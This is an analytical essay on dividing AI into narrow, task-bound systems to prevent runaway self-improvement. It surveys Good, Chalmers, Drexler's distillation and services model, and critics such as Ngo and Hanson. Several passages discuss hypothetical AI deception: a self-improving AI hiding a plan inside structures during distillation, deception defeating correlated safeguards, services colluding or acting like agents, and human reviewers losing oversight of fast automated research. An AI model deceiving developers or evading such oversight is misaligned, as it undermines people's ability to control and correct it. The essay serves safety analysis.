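# Dividing AI into narrow, task-bound systems to prevent runaway self-improvement

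## The feared runaway and the idea of dividing AI by task

Runaway self-improvement, also called an intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, faster and faster until people lose control of the process. One proposal for preventing this is task segmentation, which means building very capable AI as many separate systems, each limited to one kind of task and confined to a strict environment, so that no system could redesign itself without limit.

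Recursive self-improvement, the usual term for AI that builds its own successors, was a thought experiment for half a century. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist and AI researcher Conitzer (2026) describes how it became, within a few years, something that companies openly pursue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It explains that AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that this workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Dividing AI by task prevents runaway self-improvement only if it interrupts this cycle at some point.

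### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described the self-improvement loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a larger and much more economical successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

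Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out a step that Good leaves unstated. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than any they could have designed, and so better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and the sequence continues for as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing.

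Good's argument depends on the word "all" in his definition. He does not have to show that a machine good at mathematics would also be good at designing machines, because the machine he defines is a single system with every intellectual ability that people have. A machine that beats every mathematician but can do nothing else is not ultraintelligent in this sense, so the argument does not apply to it. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise thinks the most natural reading of Good assumes an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that makes sense for machines.

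Yet the argument depends on only one of these abilities, the skill of designing machines. It would still hold for a machine with no talent for poetry, law or military strategy, but without the design skill it fails at its second sentence. By Good's logic, then, a runaway could begin before any machine had all human abilities. Narrowness alone is no protection either, since a narrow system whose one ability is designing AI is the kind to worry about. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates superintelligence from recursive improvement. It defines general superintelligence as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of people, and treats recursive improvement as only one of four routes to it, alongside scaling, new paradigms and large collectives of AI systems.

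### The proposal and its terms

Task segmentation has two halves, and a person can accept either without the other. One half divides abilities among systems, so that one system proves theorems and another designs bridges, but neither does both. In the strictest version, no system works on AI at all. Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services is one detailed version of this half. The other half restricts each system's environment by setting technical limits on what it can read, change and reach while it works. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues for restriction alone. It recommends limiting the actions open to a system and the damage it can do, and keeping some knowledge secret from it, instead of limiting its intelligence.

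In practice, giving a system a narrow task makes it easier to limit what it can access. A system that only proves theorems doesn't need email, a bank account or the source code of its own training program, so its owners can withhold all of these with little effect on its work. A system that has to do any office job needs at least some of them.

A *specialist* is an AI system that is competent only in one bounded domain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives self-driving cars as its example of narrow systems. A *general model* is one trained system that can do many unrelated kinds of task, which is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* means by "general-purpose AI". An *agent* pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps, whereas a *tool* returns an answer or a plan and leaves the acting to people. The same language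 model can be either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone invokes it once on its own. Specialists and general models can each be agents or tools. A self-driving car is a specialist that acts, and a chat model that answers one question at a time is a general model used as a tool.

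The proposal depends mainly on distinguishing two kinds of task. A *calculation task* yields an answer about something other than AI, such as a proof or a bridge design. A *self-design task* yields something that makes AI systems more capable, such as a new training method. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between merely making a system better at a task and recursive self-improvement, which increases the system's capacity to improve. It credits this distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky's early work on "seed AI."

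Suppose a company runs four specialist AI systems. Its theorem prover receives a mathematical statement and returns a proof. Its chip-layout system receives a circuit and returns an arrangement of the components on silicon. Its training-code optimiser rewrites AI training programs to run faster on the same hardware. Its method proposer reads experimental results and suggests new ways to train AI models.

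The theorem prover does calculation. It can improve itself by training against a program that checks proofs, without setting off a runaway. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed, external standard and the process converges. They contrast it with open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. The method proposer is at the opposite extreme from the theorem prover, because everything it produces is self-design.

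The other two are harder to classify. The optimiser's work looks like routine engineering, but the company can use every hour of computing it saves to train a better model. The layout system's work counts as calculation when its chip goes into a washing machine and as self-design when the chip goes into the data centre that trains the company's next models, though the system does the same thing in both cases. Chen and colleagues mention two existing examples, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, AI systems whose discoveries of new algorithms feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. The optimiser's loop is also much faster than the layout system's. As Chan and colleagues note, a software advance can go back into research almost immediately, while better hardware typically has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

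### Chalmers's argument without general intelligence

Chalmers first restates Good's argument in terms of levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

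This still treats intelligence as one measurable thing, and many people deny that there is any such thing. So Chalmers builds a second version that does without it, and this is the version that bears on dividing AI. It has three assumptions:

1. There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. When a system has more G, its ability to create systems with G is greater in at least the same proportion.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
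3. There is some capacity H that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings an increase in H.

If all three hold, and nothing stops the systems from using their capacities, G explodes and H explodes with it. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. People write a program that programs better than they do, and it writes a better one, which writes a better one still. If systems that program better also tend to reason better about chemistry, say, their chemical reasoning improves too, even though nobody set out to improve it.

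Let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying relative to people if G′ is greater than G for people and if G′ grows at least in proportion to G along the sequence of ever better systems that starts with them. Let AI₀ be people, let AI₁ be the best system they can create, and let δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. The highest G that people can give to a system is G(AI₁). Since AI₁ has δ times as much G as people, it can create an AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁). The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold increase takes seven generations if each system has twice the capacity of its maker, and 49 if each adds 10 per cent.

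The condition on H is looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G above which every system in the line exceeds that level of H.

The argument depends on δ not shrinking towards 1. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 per cent gain that leads to 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Gains that keep halving like this multiply out to about 21 per cent in total, however many generations follow. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers grants that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he gives a parody of Good's argument, prompted by a remark from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher at teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so a "teaching explosion" should follow. It is far from clear that one would, since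 a teacher who is 10 per cent better won't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better.

Thorstad supports this kind of doubt with the example of Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. It held from 1971 to 2014 only because huge increases in labour and capital made up for an eighteen-fold drop in research productivity. Chan and colleagues count diminishing returns among the frictions on a runaway, but judge that automated research could overcome them, based on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. If Thorstad is right, there is no runaway for task segmentation to prevent, so the proposal is best understood as insurance in case Thorstad is wrong.

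No system in this second version has every human ability. Chalmers says the climb could in principle begin with a system whose overall intelligence is far below the human level, if it can improve itself or design better systems, though he adds that it isn't obvious such systems will exist. The runaway could start with the company's method proposer even if it were bad at everything except proposing methods.

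### Where a division could break the chain

Chalmers then lists three things that might prevent an explosion. There may be no interesting self-amplifying capacity, such a capacity may not correlate with abilities that matter, or something may stop systems from using the capacities they have. Chalmers offers the list as a guide for forecasters and their critics, but it also shows where task segmentation might help prevent an explosion.

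The most direct intervention is to make sure no system has G. The company would keep its theorem prover, shut down its method proposer, and have to decide what to do about the optimiser and the layout system. But it is not always clear what counts as one system. Suppose the company keeps all four, and a short script passes the proposer's ideas to the prover, which checks the mathematics, and then to the optimiser, which makes them run efficiently. The four systems and the script could perhaps build a better AI system together, even though none of the four can do so alone. Good noted in 1962 that once machines communicate closely enough, whether to count them as one or several is only "a matter of definition".

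*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) places the whole explosion at this collective level, in groups of AI agents and in people working with AI, and describes it as already under way. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is much more sceptical about the explosion but raises the related question of what the "self" in self-improvement is and where its boundary lies. To keep G out, a rule has to draw that boundary around everything that exchanges results, including the script. A rule that examined the four specialists one at a time would miss G.

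Another possibility is to let G grow while keeping dangerous abilities from growing with it. The proposer and the optimiser would get steadily better at AI research, while nothing in the company got better at designing pathogens or breaking into computers. Chalmers regards it as a substantive open question how far cognitive capacities go together, and Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. However, Chalmers also points out that although skill at design has little to do with being happy, it may well go with the ability to create happy systems, and the argument requires only that ability. Similarly, a method proposer that cannot hack may still propose the method by which another model learns to hack. In that case, the company's choice of what to train with its better methods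 protects people far more than the proposer's inability to hack does.

Or people can keep a step that G needs for themselves. Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that stops systems from manifesting their capacities, including disasters, resource shortages, disinclination and active prevention. He is inclined to think that an explosion is most likely to fail because the systems lack the motivation for it or have a contrary one. In the company, the method proposer would keep writing proposals, but only people could start a training run.

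How much this achieves depends on the step. Conitzer recounts an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where a working group tried to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon had to ask whether the term still applies when people perform some of the steps and AI greatly speeds up the rest. Conitzer remarks that this already seems to be happening. He worries about arrangements in which people only supply hardware or approve proposals. They may eventually stop understanding what they are approving, and carry on because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and he wonders whether the judge will ever go against it.

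So it matters why people hold the step. If the systems can't do it, for instance because they choose experiments badly, the loop can go no faster than people choose experiments. If the systems could do it but people have reserved it for themselves, the limit lasts only as long as the reviewers keep reviewing. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the research they surveyed is partly automated. Each improvement is evaluated by an automatic signal, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.

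### Chalmers on capacity-limited AI

Chalmers considers one half of the proposal, dividing AI by task, in three short paragraphs. He discusses the other half, confining AI, separately, as a "leakproof" singularity. He suggests that designers might limit an AI's cognitive capacities so that it is good at certain tasks people need help with but lacks features such as autonomy. It would answer questions or carry out specified tasks, and have no goals of its own. Chalmers thinks such a system might, on the face of it, pose fewer risks than an autonomous one, at least in the hands of a responsible controller.

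Chalmers doubts that dividing AI into narrow systems is feasible, because the best path to intelligence may run through general intelligence. If it is feasible, the systems will be limited, and so will any intelligence explosion that involves them, which is what people who fear the explosion want. He gives more weight to the objection that the approach is likely to be unstable in the long run. Eventually there will probably be AI with humanlike capacities, if only through brain emulation, and once someone enhances those capacities, the problems of autonomous AI return. Still, he grants that limited systems might be a useful first step, and that there is perhaps a case for developing them before autonomous ones.

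These judgements are brief and come with little argument, and the facts they rested on have changed. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and thought brain emulation would probably produce it eventually if nothing else did. General models came from machine learning instead, and Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. The instability objection no longer depends on brain emulation. The idea of building limited systems first is less plausible now, because general models already exist. Anyone who wants to divide AI by task now has to persuade companies to use specialized systems where a general model is available, or keep general models from designing their successors.

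## The case for specialists and services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed the idea of dividing AI much further than Chalmers did, in two reports for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) describes a procedure for getting safe specialists out of an AI that can already improve itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI research could become very fast without anyone building a self-improving agent, because many narrow services can together do the work. In both reports, Drexler expects recursive improvement to happen, and he offers division as a way for people to keep control of where it leads rather than to stop it.

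### The hard case

Drexler designed the 2015 procedure for a situation in which AI has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement and nobody can tell what the systems contain or how they work. Commercial and other pressures guarantee that people in this situation will use the systems anyway, even though nobody has fully solved how to control a superintelligent agent. A plan that relied on everyone having built narrow AI from the start would not help at this point, so Drexler proposes using the self-improving AI itself to make the specialists.

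He presents this as a stopgap that could give researchers more time to study long-term control and some experience with powerful systems. It might also let them use superintelligent problem-solvers on the control problem.

The procedure depends on Drexler's assumption that AI becomes able to improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can bring this about by going back to an early, harmless saved version and developing it again along a different path. Either way, the developers aren't working against an opponent. In 2019 he argued for expecting this order because a system needs only specific skills to improve algorithms, but much more general ones to model the world, form world-changing goals and carry out a plan to seize control.

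That was a reasonable guess about systems that start with no knowledge. Language models, however, learn a great deal about people, politics and deception from their training text well before they can do useful AI research. Knowing about deception doesn't make a system a dangerous agent, but it narrows the gap Drexler was counting on.

### Shrinking the AI to a bare learner

Drexler writes the act of improving an AI as an operator with three inputs:

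Improve(base, object, metric) → new AI

The base is the AI that does the rewriting, the object is the AI that it rewrites, and the metric defines what counts as better. In a runaway, the metric would be some general measure of being smarter, and each new AI would become the next base. Drexler points out that the operator should work with other metrics too, including size. So he applies it like this:

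Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that still passes the tests) → distilled AI

The initial AI appears twice because it rewrites a copy of itself. To pass the tests, the product must be able to study a suitable curriculum and then perform well on a broad range of tasks, but it doesn't have to know anything in advance.

"MDL" in the title of the 2015 report stands for minimum description length. An object's description length is roughly the length of the shortest instructions for rebuilding it. A million alternating ones and zeros have a very short description, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A vocabulary is more like the coin tosses. You can't work out from a general principle that a dog is *chien* in French and *Hund* in German, so a system that knows both words has to store them. A general method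 for learning languages can be short and still work for every language. An AI under pressure to have the shortest possible description therefore loses its stored vocabulary but keeps the method for learning languages.

Drexler notes that infants begin in roughly this state, able to learn any language but not yet knowing a word. The distilled AI couldn't work out the missing words for itself, because it would have no way to tell whether to reconstruct English, Klingon or an extinct Mayan language.

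The same pressure removes history, most of biology and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. The remaining content lies, at least implicitly, within mathematics, logic, statistics, computer science and systems science. Drexler expects plans about the outside world to be removed too, because a specific plan has to contain facts that a general learner doesn't need.

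He leaves open exactly how to measure the description's length. Turing machines, the usual choice in theory, would be impractical, so he suggests a high-level programming language with a library of ready-made algorithms that the description can refer to by number. The library is a weak point because it may include opaque algorithms whose contents add almost nothing to the measured length, so developers would have to check it separately.

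A more serious problem is that the AI doing the shrinking is the same AI that people are worried about, and it might hide a plan inside a structure that the tests require. Drexler replies that a superintelligent distillation process could presumably replace such a structure with a new, compact one that does the same job, without anyone having to understand the old one. But this fails if the AI is protecting the plan instead of minimising length. Developers then have to restart from an early version, saved before there was any plan to hide.

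To pass the tests, the distilled AI must remain capable of open-ended learning and recursive improvement, so it still has the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument. But it lacks nearly all knowledge of the world.

### Teaching the specialists

Developers next give the distilled AI some general practice in learning, make many copies of it, and teach each copy a single domain from material they have audited. Drexler calls this control over what a system receives *knowledge metering*. One copy might become a theorem prover, and another a designer of hypersonic aircraft that knows about structures, heat and aerodynamics but not language, politics or geophysics. Since each copy began almost empty, the developers know roughly what it contains even if they can't read its internal workings.

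A second, optional distillation can then shrink each specialist further, with performance on the tasks of its domain as the metric. If those tasks don't require further learning, it can also remove the ability to learn. Most specialists would lose the capacity for recursive improvement at this step, but a specialist in designing AI would keep it, because designing AI is its task. Drexler's examples of specialists include superintelligent computer architects, whose work counts as self-design when the computers they design are used to train AI.

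The tasks also carry information. A long series of requests for aircraft parts, for example, could reveal a lot about the company that makes the aircraft. Drexler proposes starting every task from the same saved state, so that nothing from earlier tasks accumulates. Under a looser policy, developers could let a specialist keep its results in a standard form, such as theorems or circuits. They could also give it a fixed interface that accepts and returns only certain kinds of content, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

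Most of this was close to ordinary practice in 2015. Drexler points out that a deep learning system could have a compact specification, and that training it on gigabytes of data produced megabytes of opaque numbers. Researchers already kept the learning method separate from what it had learned and saved copies during training.

It is less clear how much protection these measures give, because a clever system can infer facts that nobody taught it. Such inference has limits, and Drexler (2019) gives the example that no system could infer a Wikipedia article from language-free knowledge of physics. But he concedes that the limits may be extraordinarily hard to judge for informal knowledge about the world.

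He also asks which safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single cause defeats all of them, they can fail together as often as one time in ten. An AI that deceived its developers during the first distillation could be such a cause, since every specialist is derived from the model that step produces.

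### An engineering department made of specialists

In an appendix, Drexler applies the method to engineering design. If a customer wants a lighter bracket for a satellite, for example, a chat-and-sketch interface discusses the request with the customer and turns it into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator converts these into a formal description of the physical problem, such as the loads the bracket must bear and the space it must fit. If the requirements are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy, an explainer translates the difficulty into a form the interface can present to the customer.

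Design generators then propose brackets, starting where possible from a catalogue of earlier designs. Evaluators test each proposal with a simulator and score it. The cycle repeats until a design is good enough, and a curator adds designs to the catalogue if they are novel and good. Drexler describes what each part does. The table's last column lists what each part can do without, which follows from the messages that the parts exchange.

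| Part | What it knows | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch interface | The customer's language and preferences, and the terms and drawings of one branch of engineering | The ability to design anything |
| Specification generator and explainer | How to translate between annotated diagrams and formal physical descriptions | Conversation, and anything about the customer beyond the request |
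| Design generators | How to propose solutions to a physical problem, and relevant earlier designs | Human language, and who wants the product or why |
| Design evaluators | Physical constraints and measures of performance | Human language, and how to invent designs |
| Simulator | The physics needed to predict how a design behaves | The purpose of the design |
| Catalogue and curator | Past designs, and the criteria for keeping new ones | Records of customers and conversations |

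No single part combines knowledge of people with skill at design. The interface might be able to mislead a customer, but it can't design a bracket, and the design generators contain no information about customers. The catalogue lets the system improve with experience while every other part starts each task unchanged. Drexler compares its contents to a growing set of if-then rules for engineering. The catalogue should be easier to inspect than a neural network that learns on the job, because it holds designs in a standard format.

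However, the method hardly depends on what the customer wants. Drexler (2019) lists AI system architecture as a design specialty alongside integrated circuits, aerospace structures and organic synthesis. If the customer asks for a better AI system instead of a bracket, the same arrangement of parts does self-design. Drexler distinguishes between kinds of knowledge, which is different from distinguishing between calculation and self-design.

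He also admits that a system built to this template could still pose unacceptable risks. All such systems work out means to an end, which he sees as a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. A system that designs brackets is safely at one end, but it is harder to say where one that designs supply chains or military bases would fall.

### Learning and competence

By 2019 Drexler had dropped the assumption that a self-improving AI already exists, and he argued that nobody needs one. His argument begins by separating two senses of "intelligence", the ability to learn and the ability to do things well. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. In people the two abilities nearly always go together, and Drexler thinks that definitions of superintelligence since Good have confused them. He imagines a brilliant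 scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and people would still recognise the intelligence in the solutions.

AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They train a model and then release a fixed version, which can work for millions of users without changing. A system that learned a game through rewards no longer receives them when it plays after training. Developers of self-driving cars can collect the experience of a whole fleet, train a new version centrally, and send it to every car, so that no car learns by itself.

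If a highly capable system can do its work without changing in the process, its developers can test a version thoroughly and release exactly what they tested, which removes one reason to fear it.

Preventing AI systems from modifying themselves doesn't remove the feedback loop, because Chalmers's argument doesn't require any system to modify itself. A system that proposes training methods could suggest how to train a better proposer without ever changing itself. Drexler accepts this, and his model depends on stable systems building other stable systems.

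### AI research as many narrow tasks

Drexler argues that we should expect recursive improvement. If advances in AI will let people automate or speed up every human task, they will also let people automate or speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. This argument does not depend on any assumption about self-modifying agents.

Drexler also argues that such agents have no natural place in AI development. Developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips are different jobs. They exchange results but can otherwise proceed separately, and none requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers had used machine learning to find better network architectures and training algorithms, although people still had to define the range of options for each search. Drexler expected this dependence on human insight to last for some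 time, but he thought that automating even narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

Drexler calls systems of this kind *services*. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service can call on others, and some services develop new services. He argues that a full range of them, including the service of developing new ones, would amount to general intelligence, though no single system would have it. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services.

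Drexler argues that a single powerful agent would be harder to build than a set of AI services and no more useful. It would need everything the services contain, plus a way to coordinate them, and combining all this in one closed system would make it harder to test. Developers who had the technology for a self-improving agent could also use it sooner, to speed up their ordinary research. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who sees a parallel with Drexler's work on nanotechnology. In that work, Drexler came to favour factories over robots that copy themselves, and his AI services similarly allow AI to be improved without an agent that improves itself.

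Machine translation is Drexler's favourite example of a service, and it led him to relax the strict limits on knowledge that he had proposed in 2015. A perfect translator would need to understand chemistry, history, sport and human motives, because people write about all of them, but its task would still be to turn text in one language into text in another. Drexler points to a Google system that handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than a model for one pair, and whose internal encodings seemed to represent meaning largely independently of any particular language. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* (2019) that a superintelligent Google Translate would still be a translation app, though it might handle hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns.

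By 2019 the main limit was on the task, and limits on knowledge had become one optional measure among several. Drexler argues that services keep to their tasks mostly because they are optimised. Time and computing power that a service uses for anything else make it less efficient, so strong optimisation tends to eliminate such activity. This is a good argument against a translator secretly using half its computing power to plan a takeover of the world. It is weaker against abilities that take almost no extra resources to keep. A model that has read enough to translate chemistry textbooks may also be able to answer questions about chemistry, and the pressure for efficiency gives its developers little reason to train that ability away.

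### A fast loop under human direction

In this model, the capacity for self-improvement belongs to the whole collection of services. Drexler writes that as feedback loops tighten, AI could develop at a pace that "has no obvious limits", though he thinks people could readily control it.

His confidence comes from a distinction between basic research and applications. Basic research yields algorithms, training methods and other building blocks, which needn't affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them. Applications such as driving cars and treating patients affect the world directly, so they call for careful human guidance. That guidance doesn't slow the loop in which better research tools produce still better ones, because applications lie outside it.

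Drexler then distinguishes three ways people can be involved in research. In *participation*, they carry out steps of the process and may slow it down. In *guidance*, they set its objectives and assess its results. In *monitoring*, they watch things like information flows and resource use, and step in when something looks dangerous. He argues that people can give up participation to gain speed and still keep guidance and monitoring.

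In the company with four specialists, this would mean letting the method proposer's ideas go straight into training runs. People would choose the research goals, watch the process and decide what to build with the results. Someone whose main aim is to prevent a runaway would instead keep people in the improvement loop because they slow it down. The two policies can look alike from outside because both use specialists and have people in charge.

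Drexler's version would require the people monitoring it to notice problems in a process that runs much faster than they can follow, and he leaves what they should look for to later safety research. Conitzer's worry about reviewers who no longer understand what they are approving applies especially here, because Drexler's plan removes the delays that might have given them time to understand it.

### What Drexler concedes

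Drexler acknowledges that his 2015 techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with superintelligent and effectively unconstrained abilities. In 2019 he added that a group of services might come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. But he thinks developers can readily prevent deliberate collusion between the parts by giving them different knowledge and opposing roles.

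Services would also make dangerous agents easier to build. A comprehensive range of services would include developing new AI systems, so a customer could order an autonomous agent that modifies itself. Drexler expects someone to create artificial general intelligence unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He hopes that by then the world would have superintelligent security services and so be better able to withstand such agents. He also worries about people who use services to do harm, and about open-ended agents with goals such as making money, which he thinks present particularly difficult problems.

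These are large concessions for anyone who hopes that division will prevent runaway self-improvement. If every company adopted Drexler's model, self-modifying agents would become less necessary but also cheaper to make. Preventing people from building them would still require a rule about what customers may order, and someone to enforce it.

### Early replies from Ngo and Hanson

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, presents his objection as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure it is safe, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

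Ngo gives his own essay as one example of a task he can't see how to divide between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he went, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and if many services need similar faculties, merging those services may be more efficient. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does, because he expects systems that learn their own structure to perform better. Without that requirement, he says, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

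An overseer that combines services for unfamiliar tasks would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which are much of what makes an agent dangerous. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, and that the real disagreement is about whether such an overseer could compete. Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them, and the combined system may well end up with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

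Ngo still finds much of the forecast plausible. He is sympathetic to the claim that services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses people at nearly everything. He thinks the model describes the early steps towards general AI well but the later, more dangerous period badly.

The economist Robin Hanson is more favourable to Drexler. He sees the dispute as one about "lumpiness", meaning how many tasks belong together because splitting them up would be inefficient. Drexler expects these groups of tasks to be smaller than his critics do. One critic, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, argues that in deep learning, systems trained end to end have done better than those whose structure people designed. Shah therefore expects services to come first and a single agent to outperform them at most tasks later.

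Hanson compares such predictions to those of Marx and Engels, who expected each industry to end up with one dominant monopolist. Economists have since studied why firms make some things and buy others. Firms tend to do work in-house when it needs tight coordination with their central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer think that unregulated firms would become huge. Hanson adds that anyone who fears very large AI firms should want governments to remove policies that favour size, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

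The comparison is a good reason not to assume a single all-purpose AI. But it doesn't clearly favour Drexler on research, the work that matters most for runaway self-improvement. Firms keep work in-house when it needs tight coordination and its results are hard to specify in advance, and both are often true of research. Firms also have to manage more people as they grow, whereas a developer who has trained a general model can run it on one more kind of task at little extra cost. Gwern (2016) had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will tend to give way to agents.

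But the replies are mostly about whether services can keep up with unified agents, and Drexler's claim that AI can improve recursively without a self-improving agent doesn't depend on the answer. If Ngo and Shah are right, unified agents will eventually take over recursive improvement from the services, which will otherwise keep driving it.

### Drexler after language models

In 2023, when GPT-4 had just shown how much a single language model could do, Drexler reviewed the 2019 report section by section. He judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. Developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models, and using AI feedback to train them, so AI was contributing to AI development without any model modifying itself. The models had also learned an enormous amount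 without acting in the world, which strengthened his distinction between learning and competence.

Other parts of the report had held up less well. Drexler had imagined a separate specialized system for each service, but a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complex to build. He now thought general agents might be easier to reach than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them even though he saw little value in them. He also worried that language models, which readily play roles, might play the role of a dangerous agent. He still maintained that a powerful unified agent is riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable set of agents with limited tasks, and he expected the main threat to come from people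 who misuse AI or handle it irresponsibly.

Drexler found some support for his view in how developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He concluded that general ability makes specialization easier. It does, but the resulting specialist differs from the one he described in 2015. His aircraft designer starts with almost no knowledge and learns only aerodynamics and related subjects. A specialist made from a language model has already been trained on a large share of everything people have written, and developers then try to confine it to one job. The job may be just as narrow, but the developers no longer have the assurance of knowing what they taught it.

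Drexler has kept the rest of his position. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, he proposes that competing AI systems draw up plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, and specialized systems carry out tasks within fixed limits on their authority and resources. He remarks in *AI Prospects* that being a generalist becomes a specialized role in such an arrangement.

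In another essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that AI is already improving recursively, through many tools that each make some part of research easier. Researchers once had to work out by hand, for each new family of models, the gradients that tell a training program how to adjust a network. When software took over this work, many more people could experiment with neural networks. Better methods for choosing training settings have often reduced the computation needed to a tenth or less of what a simple exhaustive search would use. Many of the tools are now AI systems themselves, and they get better as the research does. Drexler regards the comprehensive automation of research as only a matter of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same trend at the company, which delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems but does not yet have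 a system that designs its successor on its own.

Drexler observes in the same essay that removing one bottleneck in research brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would bring a revolution. If he is right, people could hold back the revolution by keeping a few important bottlenecks in place, even with thousands of AI tools working on everything else. Drexler doesn't recommend this, because he wants faster progress and believes people can steer it.

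## The case for forbidding only the dangerous combination of abilities

In Drexler's model, every AI system has a bounded task. A looser proposal would let a system have any two of three properties: high capability, the ability to do many kinds of work, and the freedom to act on its own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre bases a plan for regulation on this idea in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a rival proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They start from a similar list of three properties but would remove a different one. They would let an AI system understand almost anything but give it no goals.

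### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads "AGI", the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote, only people combined high levels of all three. He argues that an AI system with the same combination could replace people instead of assisting them, and design improved versions of itself. Someone would then only need to ask the system to improve itself, or allow it to, for runaway self-improvement to occur.

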